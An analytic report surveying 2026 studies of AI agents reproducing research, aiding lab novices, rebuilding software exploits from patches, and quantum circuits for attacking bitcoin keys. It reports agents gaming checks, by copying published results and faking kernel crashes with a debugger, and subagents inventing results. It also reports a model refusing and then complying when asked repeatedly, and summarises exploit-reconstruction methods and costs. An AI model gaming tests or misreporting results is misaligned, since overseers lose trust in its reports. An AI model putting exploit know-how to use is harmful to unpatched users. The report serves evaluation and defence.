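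A program then compared the tables cell by cell, but the agents never saw the comparison, so they couldn't use it to guide their work. The most common entries were regression coefficients, which estimate how strongly one thing varies with another. Depending on the agent, 75 to 91 percent of the reproduced coefficients had the right sign. Guessing "positive" every time would have been right 68 percent of the time. The lowest and highest scores both came from GPT-5.4, running in different agent software.

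The best combination put more than 80 percent of the coefficients it produced within the original paper's margin of error (the 95 percent confidence interval). But it failed to produce 14 percent of the coefficients, so the share of all coefficients it got right by this standard is nearer 70 percent. Whole tables were harder, and no agent earned the top grade (roughly, numbers within 2 percent of the originals) on more than about a quarter of them.

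Many of the failures came from details the papers left out. One paper didn't say how its data coded political parties. Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrats, while GPT-5.4 correctly assumed 200. Kohler and colleagues attribute the largest share of discrepancies to omissions like this, although a language model assigned the causes and a human check confirmed only 33 of 49. A single unreported choice can make an agent fail even when it has everything else it needs. If the agent had been able to see a score, it would have noticed the problem and tried the other code.

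Agents without a score also can't tell a good run from a bad one. When the team reran two of the agents on 20 papers, a quarter to a third of the coefficients differed between runs by more than the original margin of error.

These success rates are probably higher than agents would achieve on ordinary papers, because independent researchers had already confirmed that all 48 were reproducible. The models may also have seen some of the papers in training. A comparison of five papers published before the models' training cutoff and five published after it showed no sign of this, but ten papers are too few to rule it out. The precautions against cheating seem to have been necessary, because in early versions of the experiment, agents that could see the published results often copied them.

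In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a whole paper except for one figure. The agent had an hour, internet access and a seventh of a data-centre graphics card to run the experiment, on a smaller scale if necessary, and draw the missing figure.

A scaled-down experiment has no exact right answer, so the team used GPT-5.5 as the grader, which could inspect the agent's code and compare the agent's figure with the original. The grade depended on how well the figures matched, whether the experiment really tested the paper's claim, and whether the agent had cheated.

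The team then used these marks to train Faraday, a comparatively small model that plans experiments while GPT-5.5 writes the code. Faraday was tested on papers that applied AI to the sciences, a kind it had not seen in training, and it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60 percent of tasks. Its average score was 6 percent higher than Claude's and 8 percent higher than GPT-5.5's.

The margins are small, and they come from the same kind of judge that Faraday was trained to score well with. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work, but the reported comparison covers only attempts that the judge had already rated higher. The papers were also well known, so a figure missing from the agent's copy could still have been online or in a model's training data. The experiment is more interesting as a training method, because it suggests that a language model with a marking scheme can partly replace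 an automatic evaluator. If that works in other fields, the lack of an automatic evaluator will limit agents less than it does now.

### Hiding the method

Reproducing a number from a known method is weak evidence that an agent could have found the method. *ResearchClawBench* (2026), a benchmark from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, comes closer to testing that ability. It has 40 tasks in ten fields, each based on a published paper. The agent receives a research question, related papers and the raw data, but not the target paper. Experts turned each target paper's main results into a marking scheme, which GPT-5.1 used to score the agent's work. A score of 50 out of 100 means the agent matched the paper, and a higher score means it surpassed it.

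The best agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, averaged 21.5, with averages ranging from 32.3 in physics to 5.5 in neuroscience. Taking the best result from any of the seven agents on each task raises the overall average only to 24.6, because the agents mostly struggled with the same tasks. Someone trying to recover a hidden finding would therefore gain little by running several of these agents, and without the target paper wouldn't know which one had succeeded.

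Agents seldom failed because their code wouldn't run. More often they chose the wrong data processing or comparison, or missed the mechanism that explained the result. In one task, they had to estimate from measurement data how accurately a quantum computer had run random circuits. OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs a language model as an agent, scored highest of the seven agents, at 27.45. It found that accuracy falls as circuits get deeper, and scored 47 on one part of the marking scheme, close to a match. But it left out a model of the errors and several cross-checks that supported the paper's estimates.

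The scores may be too low for an agent that reaches a good answer by a different method. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) argues that tests with a fixed answer key measure "recovery rather than discovery", because they struggle to credit a well-supported claim that the original paper never made. This objection is weaker for a withheld result, where recovery is what matters, but a marking scheme built around Google's design might still fail a better circuit that used another method.

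An earlier benchmark, *FIRE-Bench* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It asked agents to rediscover established findings about how language models behave, and scored their claims against those in the original study. The score, F1, combines the share of the original findings that an agent recovered with the share of its own claims that were correct. The best agents scored below 50 out of 100, and their results varied a lot between runs. Most failures came from planning the research, especially designing proper controls, and from drawing conclusions from the evidence, while comparatively few came from coding. A newer project, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), breaks each target paper's main finding into smaller discoveries for grading, which should make it easier to see how far an agent got.

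Schrottenloher knew which figures he had to match and could check whether he had matched them. An agent that has to rediscover an unknown finding can stop at the first plausible pattern, as OpenClaw seems to have done, because it has no sign that there is more to find.

### Two unpublished papers

When a benchmark is built on published papers, the answers may be in the training data or on the web. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided this problem by using two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. They gave an agent each paper's central question and asked that paper's authors to review what the agent produced. They call this a shadow evaluation.

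The first paper, Personas, asked whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second, TabPFN, called for a warning system for models that make predictions from tables of data. The system had to raise an alarm when a change in the data made the predictions less accurate, but not when the change was harmless. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at which approaches looked promising, and helped choose a budget they thought sufficient.

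Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. It had $3,000 to spend on the language model and further credit for graphics cards. It also had its own computer with full internet access, and six days to work, including a one-day extension. It could hand work to subagents and ask AI reviewers for comments on its drafts.

The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. The original authors then rejected both papers.

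| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early approaches. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small datasets that were often artificial or hand-picked, and abandoned them as soon as a test failed. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches, dropped all of them within fourteen hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that a model's inner workings offer no useful warning signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

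Kirgis and colleagues describe this as poor judgment about what publishable research requires, and they found four other recurring failures. The agents didn't respond creatively to criticism, but added caveats and narrowed their claims. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents also didn't start again, although they could have given the problem to a new subagent with no record of the failed attempts.

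The agents also managed their resources badly. Both runs ended with less than half of the $3,000 spent, and one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer. Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a review.

The AI reviewers were the closest thing these agents had to an evaluator, but they were a poor substitute. A circuit's score shows whether a particular change helped, but a review that recommends a weak reject mixes fatal flaws with minor complaints, and the agent has to work out which ones matter. The reviewers also rejected nearly everything, and since both papers were bad, it's unclear whether they would have recognised a good one.

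The problem wasn't dishonesty, since the agents dropped their initial claims when the evidence went against them, even though those claims would have been easier to publish. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the coordinating agent caught it each time. The agents also produced a few minor findings that interested the reviewers, including a sign that a model can learn the style of harmful answers without becoming more generally harmful.

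A weakness of OpenClaw could have explained the failures, so the team repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent had the opposite budgeting problem. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for properly testing its best candidate or writing the paper. It did find a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. Otherwise the team saw almost all the same failures, and this paper also reported a negative result and made no new contribution.

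Two papers can't establish a success rate. An agent that could answer one in three such questions would fail both 44 percent of the time. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and count only five runs in all: two pilots, the two main runs and the repeat. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. I put more weight on the specific faults they found than on the scores, because it is wrong to conclude from six failed attempts that something is impossible, whoever reviews the paper.

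The team's own views could matter too. In their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI systems that improve themselves. According to the paper, some of the core team think runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. The team recruited collaborators who disagreed, published the reviews, and hopes to include opponents in the core team of later studies. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30 percent for the chance of at least a weak acceptance, so the outcome didn't surprise most of them. The team plans to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

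The experiment also differs from the circuit competition in two ways unrelated to an evaluator. Contestants could redirect their agents, whereas these agents worked alone. A researcher who read the AI reviews on the second day and told the agent to start over might have got a much better paper. The TabPFN agent also concluded that the task couldn't be done, and it had nothing like Google's proof to show otherwise.

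### Novices in a laboratory

Physical work adds another difficulty, because somebody has to carry out what the model suggests. Unlike the circuit competition, though, it has been studied in a randomised trial of how much language models help people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 the internet alone. The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, without technical guidance from staff.

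The main measure was how many people completed all three tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

The trial had so few successes that it gives only a very rough estimate of the size of the effect. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

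Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it uses far more of the data.

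Tests on a computer, by contrast, showed a large gain. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), accuracy rose from about 5 percent for novices with only the internet to just over 17 percent for novices with language models. The one exception was a test requiring long written answers about virology, where the two groups did about equally well. The paper's figure of 4.16 times as accurate appears to be a ratio of odds.

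The gap is probably due in part to the novices being unable to check what the models told them. On the cloning task, the models often gave wrong answers, and participants with AI requested materials sooner than those without it but chose the right ones no more often. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and the AI group found the models less helpful as the eight weeks went on.

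Hong and colleagues warn that high scores on knowledge tests, including some in 2026 documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, may overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory. The earlier hands-on studies they found, including one that Anthropic reported in 2025, were small, short or both. Their own trial received funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, but the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

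The 5.2 percent is not an estimate of how many novices could make a dangerous virus with AI. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than it would be for someone starting alone. But participants could use the models only during sessions, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More practised users might have benefited more from the models.

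The models date from mid-2025 and include Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the study. The team had access to versions without the usual safety classifiers, so refusals from those classifiers can't explain the small effect. But Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them have continued to improve.

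## Can agents rebuild withheld software vulnerabilities from patches and advisories?

Agents can often rebuild withheld vulnerabilities from patches and advisories. In February 2026, researchers reported that agents starting with little more than a patch had triggered over half of a sample of Linux flaws, for about $4 an attempt. Building a working attack takes much more effort, but by June Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had built one for 8 of 21 Windows patches. Finding a flaw without a patch is harder than rebuilding one from a patch, and much of the argument about Mythos Preview comes from confusing the two.

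When developers fix a security flaw, they release a patch (the corrected code) and usually a short advisory listing the affected versions and the flaw's severity. Many flaws also get an entry in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The working attack, or exploit, often stays private. Anyone who reconstructs it can use it against computers that don't have the patch. Security researchers call a publicly known flaw an N-day, where N is the number of days since it became public. A zero-day is a flaw that the developers don't know about.

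A patch is a much better clue than the resource figures Google published for its circuits, because comparing the old code with the new shows exactly what changed. Until recently, this comparison was slow, specialised work. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that the WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's patch in 2017, and that a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks in 2023. It also cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

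### Checking an attempt

As with the circuit, an agent can test its own work. It needs a copy of the program from before the patch and one from after. If an input crashes the old copy but not the new one, the agent has very probably triggered the flaw that the patch fixed. Such an input is a proof of concept. It shows that the agent can trigger the flaw on demand, but a crash alone doesn't give an attacker control of the machine.

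A checker can also test for control. In their Firefox experiment, Xiao and colleagues put a random secret in a file that the browser's scripting engine shouldn't be able to read. An exploit counted only if it returned the secret on the old version and failed on the new one. In their Windows experiment, the checker ran each attempt from an ordinary user account and tested whether that account gained full control of the system.

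This feedback is coarser than the circuit's score, which falls when an agent removes ten gates. An almost finished exploit fails the test just as a hopeless one does. Agents partly make up for this with a debugger, which pauses a program and shows what is in its memory. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and found that they usually reached the code they were targeting, even when they failed to trigger the flaw.

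Agents sometimes cheat on these tests. In four of Pu and colleagues' cases, an agent faked a crash by using the debugger to interfere with the kernel directly. The team counted these as failures and added rules to detect them. Google similarly had to repair its testing code after Trail of Bits fooled it.

Some flaws, such as one that lets the wrong person log in, don't cause a crash. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that they lose their near-perfect way of confirming the model's reports when it reports such logic flaws.

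### From public records to crashes

Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the whole job in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*. Their system, CVE-GENIE, used separate agents to summarise the public records, install the vulnerable version, attack it and write a program to verify the attack. Other agents criticised the results. The team ran the system on 841 flaws in software with public source code. The flaws were all published between June 2024 and May 2025, after the training cutoffs of the models it used.

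CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of the flaws (51 percent) in up to three runs, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. In a smaller pilot, a successful reproduction took about 18 minutes. In an earlier project, 43 people spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws by hand, or almost ten hours per flaw. The projects covered different flaws, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the time saved.

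Of the 428 successes, 231 had no public proof of concept, so the agents weren't just copying published attacks. Ullah and colleagues also took 15 flaws that the system could reproduce reliably and withheld some of the information. The system still reproduced 10 without the patch, 11 without the advisory and 9 from the catalogue's short description alone. A brief public notice is evidently enough for some flaws, though these were easy cases by design.

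Many of CVE-GENIE's failures had little to do with security. *FORGE* (2026), a later paper on automated exploitation, counts 110 cases where CVE-GENIE couldn't set up the software, 198 where it hit its time or cost limit, and 52 other technical errors. *FORGE* also lists success rates from other studies, ranging from 13 percent of 40 critical flaws in web applications to 87 percent of 15 assorted flaws. These samples differ so much that ranking the agents by their percentages makes little sense.

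Pu and colleagues tested an agent on 100 flaws in the Linux kernel. This is a harder target because the kernel is huge and many of its flaws appear only after a particular series of operations. The flaws came from KernelCTF, a Google program that pays researchers for attacks on the kernel, so all of them were known to be exploitable. The agent received the patch, the source code and a virtual machine running the vulnerable kernel, but no internet access.

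Using GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent triggered 56 of the 100 flaws in a single run. Attempts, including failed ones, took 19 minutes and cost $4.02 on average, or about $7 per success. A second run triggered 52, and repeated attempts brought the total to 64 before it stopped rising. The success rate was 29 percent for flaws that depend on the exact timing of two operations, compared with 64 percent for the rest.

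The agent's success doesn't seem to come from remembering attacks in its training data. It triggered 59 percent of the flaws patched before that data ended and 52 percent of those patched afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agent succeeded in 6 of 13 cases when the developer's patch note didn't mention a problem that anyone could trigger, compared with 6 of 8 when the note gave the steps for triggering it. These samples are tiny, but a developer would be unwise to rely on a vague note to hide a flaw.

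Pu and colleagues needed only one agent with a few tools. When Ullah and colleagues merged all of CVE-GENIE's agents into one, the single agent failed on all 15 test flaws. Better models probably explain some of the difference. Pu and colleagues also used ordinary software to set up each vulnerable kernel before the agent started, so the agent didn't have to do the step where CVE-GENIE's results varied most.

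### From crashes to working attacks

Turning a crash into an exploit takes further work. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic tested this step with Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time. They gave it a list of 100 known Linux flaws, and it picked 40 that looked exploitable. For more than half of those 40, it then wrote attacks that gained full control of the system. In a few cases it referred to already published descriptions of attacks, so this test is weak evidence of independent reconstruction.

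Xiao and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, testing six of Anthropic's models on recent patches. For 18 flaws in Firefox's scripting engine, each model saw the code change but not the advisory, the original bug report or the developer's test. For 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, each model had Microsoft's advisory, the compiled programs from before and after the patch, and an approximate reconstruction of the source code, but not the source code itself.

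| Test | Flaws | Triggered | Working attacks | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ullah and colleagues, open-source software | 841 | 428 | not counted separately | $2.77 per flaw | about 18 minutes per success, in the pilot |
| Pu and colleagues, Linux | 100 | 56 | not tested | $4.02 per flaw | 19 minutes per flaw |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox, Mythos Preview | 18 | 14 | 8 | not reported | about 12 hours for all 8 attacks |
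| Xiao and colleagues, Windows, Mythos Preview | 21 | 18 | 8 | $2,200 for the crashes, $15,700 for the attacks | all crashes within 6 hours |

On Windows, producing a crash cost about $120 and building a full attack cost about $2,000, so studies that count only crashes make reconstruction look much cheaper than it is. The models differed far more on attacks than on crashes. Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, crashed 15 of the 21 Windows targets but built no full attack. On Firefox, it triggered 11 flaws and built two attacks.

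These attacks alone wouldn't be enough to break into a stranger's computer. The Firefox test ran the scripting engine without the browser's other defences, and the Windows attacks require the attacker to already have an account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues add that real attackers also have to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection.

They nevertheless conclude that one person could turn a month's patches into exploits "in a single afternoon", for a few thousand dollars and without specialised expertise, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Mythos Preview built attacks for fewer than half of the patches, and the Windows set cost $15,700. The Firefox set took about 12 hours, even counting only the fastest of three attempts at each flaw and assuming that work on all the flaws ran in parallel. No novices took part, and specialists had built the test environment.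 Carlini and colleagues do say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning, but they don't say how often this failed.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave only selected companies and open-source developers access to the model, through a program called Project Glasswing that was meant to let them fix flaws first. It also withheld the details of more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found, because developers hadn't patched them yet.

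Carlini and colleagues published hashes of the unreleased reports and exploits in place of some of those details. They promised to replace each hash with the document once the disclosure process was over, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw to the developers. Google had also published hashes of its circuits, but with a proof that the circuits passed a test. A hash alone shows only that someone had a particular file at the time, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the file could be empty. Outsiders therefore had to judge the model mostly by a few patched flaws that Anthropic described in full, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD and a 17-year-old one in a related system, FreeBSD.

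Within two days, Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that small, cheap models could recover much of the published analysis. Fort concludes that the system around a model matters more than the model. This conclusion favors his own company, AISLE, where he is founder and chief scientist, because it builds an AI system for finding and patching security flaws. Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells models.

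Fort gave eight models the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, explained what the function did and asked for a security assessment. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Results varied widely on the OpenBSD flaw, which takes more mathematical reasoning. One model recovered the whole published explanation, another recovered part of it, and a third rated the code as robust.

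A critic then pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the corrected FreeBSD function. Fort responded by running six models three times each on both the vulnerable and fixed versions. Every run flagged the vulnerable code, but 12 of the 18 runs also flagged the fixed code, and three models did so every time. Only one model was right in all its runs. The correct answers on the vulnerable code are therefore less impressive, although the models explained the real flaw sensibly.

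At that error rate, a model reading 10,000 sound functions would raise more than 6,000 false alarms. The rate should be lower in practice, because most code looks less suspicious than a function that recently had a serious flaw. A system could also weed out false alarms by running the program, which Fort didn't let the models do. Somebody would still have to build that system and pay for the search.

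Anthropic's search for flaws in OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The model rated the files by how likely they were to contain flaws, and separate agents then examined different files, starting with the most promising. They found the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues write that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. They published this before Fort's test, but it is still a good answer to the argument that a cheap model could have done the same, because Fort's models started from what the search had found.

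Fort acknowledges this limitation and calls his results an upper bound on what the models would find unaided. He replies that a well-designed system would do the narrowing down. AISLE has some evidence for that. It says its system has found more than 180 catalogued flaws in over 30 projects, including 15 in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. That record shows that finding serious flaws didn't require Mythos Preview, but not that small models were enough, because AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's.

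Other attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, the security company Vidoc reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in three out of three runs with Claude Opus 4.6, but in none with GPT-5.4. A forum reply to AISLE, posted with *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, says that even leading models missed the flaws without hints in an experiment by another company, Semgrep. This account is second-hand and comes from a critic, so it deserves less weight than Fort's published transcripts.

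Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* points out that Anthropic claimed Mythos Preview was better at exploiting flaws as well as finding them. The evidence for a real jump is stronger for exploitation. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on an earlier set of Firefox flaws, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Fort's small models suggested plausible-sounding attacks, but he never ran them, and he accepts that Mythos Preview stands apart in exploitation.

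Fort's test is more relevant to N-days than to finding unknown flaws. It gave models the right function, which is unrealistic for a search of a whole operating system but close to what an attacker has after reading a patch. Cheap models can probably already help such an attacker understand many flaws, though turning that understanding into an attack is harder for now.

### When will anyone be able to run such a model?

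Anthropic can restrict Mythos Preview, monitor its use or withdraw it, but developers can't do any of this with an open-weight model that anyone can download and run privately. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The gap was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

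The estimate comes from a set of 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The simulated attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not a leading model even at its release, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was longer than the estimated range.

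The open models were also cheaper. At list prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after being asked again a few times. The simulated networks had no defenders, so real targets could be harder. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

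Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November. That forecast is shaky because the open models had caught up with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which AISI says doesn't predict whether later open models will match the much larger jump made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A later joint test by the British and American institutes suggests that they hadn't yet. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that this open-weight model beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

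### Faster attacks and faster patching

Rebuilding a vulnerability in a few hours helps an attacker only if some targets haven't installed the patch, and few organisations patch that quickly. For the Firefox flaws that Xiao and colleagues studied, the fix was typically in public code for 19 days before Mozilla released it to users. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly updates between major versions. On Windows, Microsoft's automatic service for organisations takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

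A 19-day patching delay gives attackers no time to use an exploit that takes a month to build, but more than 18 days to use one that takes 12 hours. Cutting the delay to a week greatly reduces that exposure, to six and a half days, but doesn't eliminate it.

Linux fixes take longer to reach users because they have to pass from the main version to several maintained versions and then to products such as Ubuntu and Android. Pu and colleagues cite research finding that this often takes dozens of days and sometimes more than half a year, and the original patch is public throughout. Medical devices and industrial control systems can take even longer to patch, since their owners may have to wait for a maintenance window or for the manufacturer.

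Organisations that can't install every patch at once often start with the flaws that attackers seem most likely to use. That choice is harder when agents can easily rebuild flaws from patches. Microsoft had rated exploitation as less likely or unlikely for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws, yet Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full attack for at least one. But defenders can use the same tools to build a working proof of concept, which lets them check which of their versions are vulnerable and decide what to patch first.

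Anthropic argues that the abilities that make these models dangerous also make them invaluable for finding and fixing flaws. This seems plausible in the long run, because a fix permanently removes a flaw from every machine that installs it. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage eventually, but say attackers could have it at first if AI companies release such models carelessly.

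So far, finding flaws has been much quicker than fixing them. When Carlini and colleagues wrote their post, after about a month of testing, developers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws the model had found, though it was early and people were still checking the reports before sending them out. Each of the thousands of fixes still to come will also be a public patch that attackers can study, and the owners of slow-to-update machines will have far more patches to install.

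## How much closer does a better circuit bring an attacker to breaking a key?

A better circuit brings an attacker only slightly closer, because today's quantum computers are far too small to run it. An exploit for a Windows flaw, by contrast, runs on existing computers. The best competition circuit at the July cutoff, once adapted to table lookups, needs about a quarter fewer gates to break a key than Google's lower-gate design, but it needs almost as large a machine as Google's lower-qubit design.

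To steal bitcoin with the circuit, an attacker would have to build the rest of Shor's algorithm around it and protect the calculation from errors. The attacker would also need a quantum computer large enough to run the algorithm and a public key to attack.

### From one addition to a full attack

The point addition is the most complete part, and the adapted circuit gets about 0.2 percent of random additions wrong. Each of the 28 additions takes 1.68 million Toffoli gates, including lookups, so a full attack would take about 47 million. That is 27 percent fewer than the roughly 64 million Google's lower-gate circuit would take.

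An attack that needs fewer gates runs faster. Babbush and colleagues assume that the control system of a superconducting quantum computer takes 10 microseconds to react to a measurement. They add 50% for overhead, so each Toffoli gate takes 15 microseconds. They also assume that the attacker has run the first half of the algorithm in advance, which leaves half of the gates to run once the public key appears.

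Speed matters most in what Babbush and colleagues call an on-spend attack. A bitcoin payment reveals the owner's public key before the network records the payment in its ledger as part of a new block of payments. A thief who computes the private key in that time can send a rival payment of the same coins and offer a higher fee to have it recorded first. Blocks arrive at random, on average ten minutes apart, so the chance that no block arrives for t minutes is e^(−t/10). For nine minutes, this is just under 41 percent, which is the success rate they give for their attack.

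The table below applies the same assumptions to four circuits. It uses Google's gate ceilings before the final rounding, so the times are slightly shorter than the ones Google published.

| Circuit, with table lookups | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates, 28 additions | Full run | After the key appears | Chance of beating the next block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | at most 1,191 | 81 million | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 36% |
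| Google, fewest gates | at most 1,441 | 64 million | 16 minutes | 8 minutes | 45% |
| Competition circuit, adapted | 1,162 | 47 million | 12 minutes | 6 minutes | 55% |
| Ping-pong circuit, repaired | 1,419 | 38 million | 9 minutes | 5 minutes | 62% |

For a thief who already had the machine, the better circuit would raise the chance of success from 45 to 55 percent, but buying more machines could raise it further. Babbush and colleagues estimate that 11 machines working together, each with the first half of the work already done, would be 6.5 times as fast as one. The better circuit also does little against currencies that record payments faster. On Litecoin, where blocks are 2.5 minutes apart, the thief's chance would rise from about 4 to 9 percent. On Ethereum, where blocks are 12 seconds apart, the thief would have almost no chance.

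These times count only Toffoli gates. The lookups also add so many simpler operations that the adapted circuit has about 23 times as many instructions. Long and colleagues warn that these operations could be significant on some types of machine.

Nobody has assembled and tested the full circuit. Long and colleagues tested the adapted addition one call at a time, and also ran sequences of four calls with tables of at most 32 points to check that the circuit cleaned up after each one. A real attack needs 28 calls with tables of 65,536 points, followed by the Fourier transforms and a final calculation on an ordinary computer. They say they will make no claims about the full algorithm until someone has assembled it and evaluated it end to end. The remaining work looks more like engineering than an unsolved problem, because the missing parts are standard and an ordinary computer could check the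 chain of additions for one choice of u and v at a time.

### What error correction adds

Google's estimate assumes that about one physical operation in a thousand goes wrong. At that rate, errors would ruin a calculation with tens of millions of gates almost immediately. Error correction prevents this by repeatedly measuring groups of the physical qubits that make up each logical qubit. These measurements reveal errors but not the stored value. The estimate uses half a million physical qubits for about 1,200 logical ones, or roughly 400 each.

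A better circuit can shrink the quantum computer an attacker needs by using fewer logical qubits. The adapted competition circuit uses 29 fewer logical qubits than Google's lower-qubit design, a reduction of 2.4 percent. If the number of physical qubits falls by the same proportion, the attacker needs about 12,000 fewer, down from half a million.

Using fewer gates can also help, because the logical qubits then don't have to be as reliable. The adapted circuit has 42 percent fewer gates than Google's lower-qubit design, so it can tolerate an error rate per gate about 1.7 times as high. But this higher tolerance saves few physical qubits, because in the surface code, the error-correction method Google assumes, a modest increase in physical qubits makes errors many times rarer.

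The competition's 825-qubit circuit may help someone with a small machine less than its qubit count suggests. If somebody adapted it to table lookups, it would use about 30 percent fewer logical qubits than Google's lower-qubit design, but about 170 times as many gates. Each logical qubit would then have to be much more reliable, which takes more physical qubits per logical qubit and could use up much of the saving. The attack would need 28 additions, or about 13.7 billion gates, which would take roughly 57 hours at Google's assumed speed. That is fast enough to attack a key that has been public for years.

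### How large are today's machines?

Google's estimate of half a million qubits is for a machine far larger than its existing chips but with similar hardware, in which each qubit is connected to four neighbours on a flat grid. Other designs need fewer qubits but are harder to build. Some error-correcting codes pack more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones by connecting qubits that are far apart. Babbush and colleagues say such a code could reduce the requirement to about 100,000 superconducting qubits. However, each qubit would need seven connections, some of them long, and nobody has demonstrated this in a superconducting machine.

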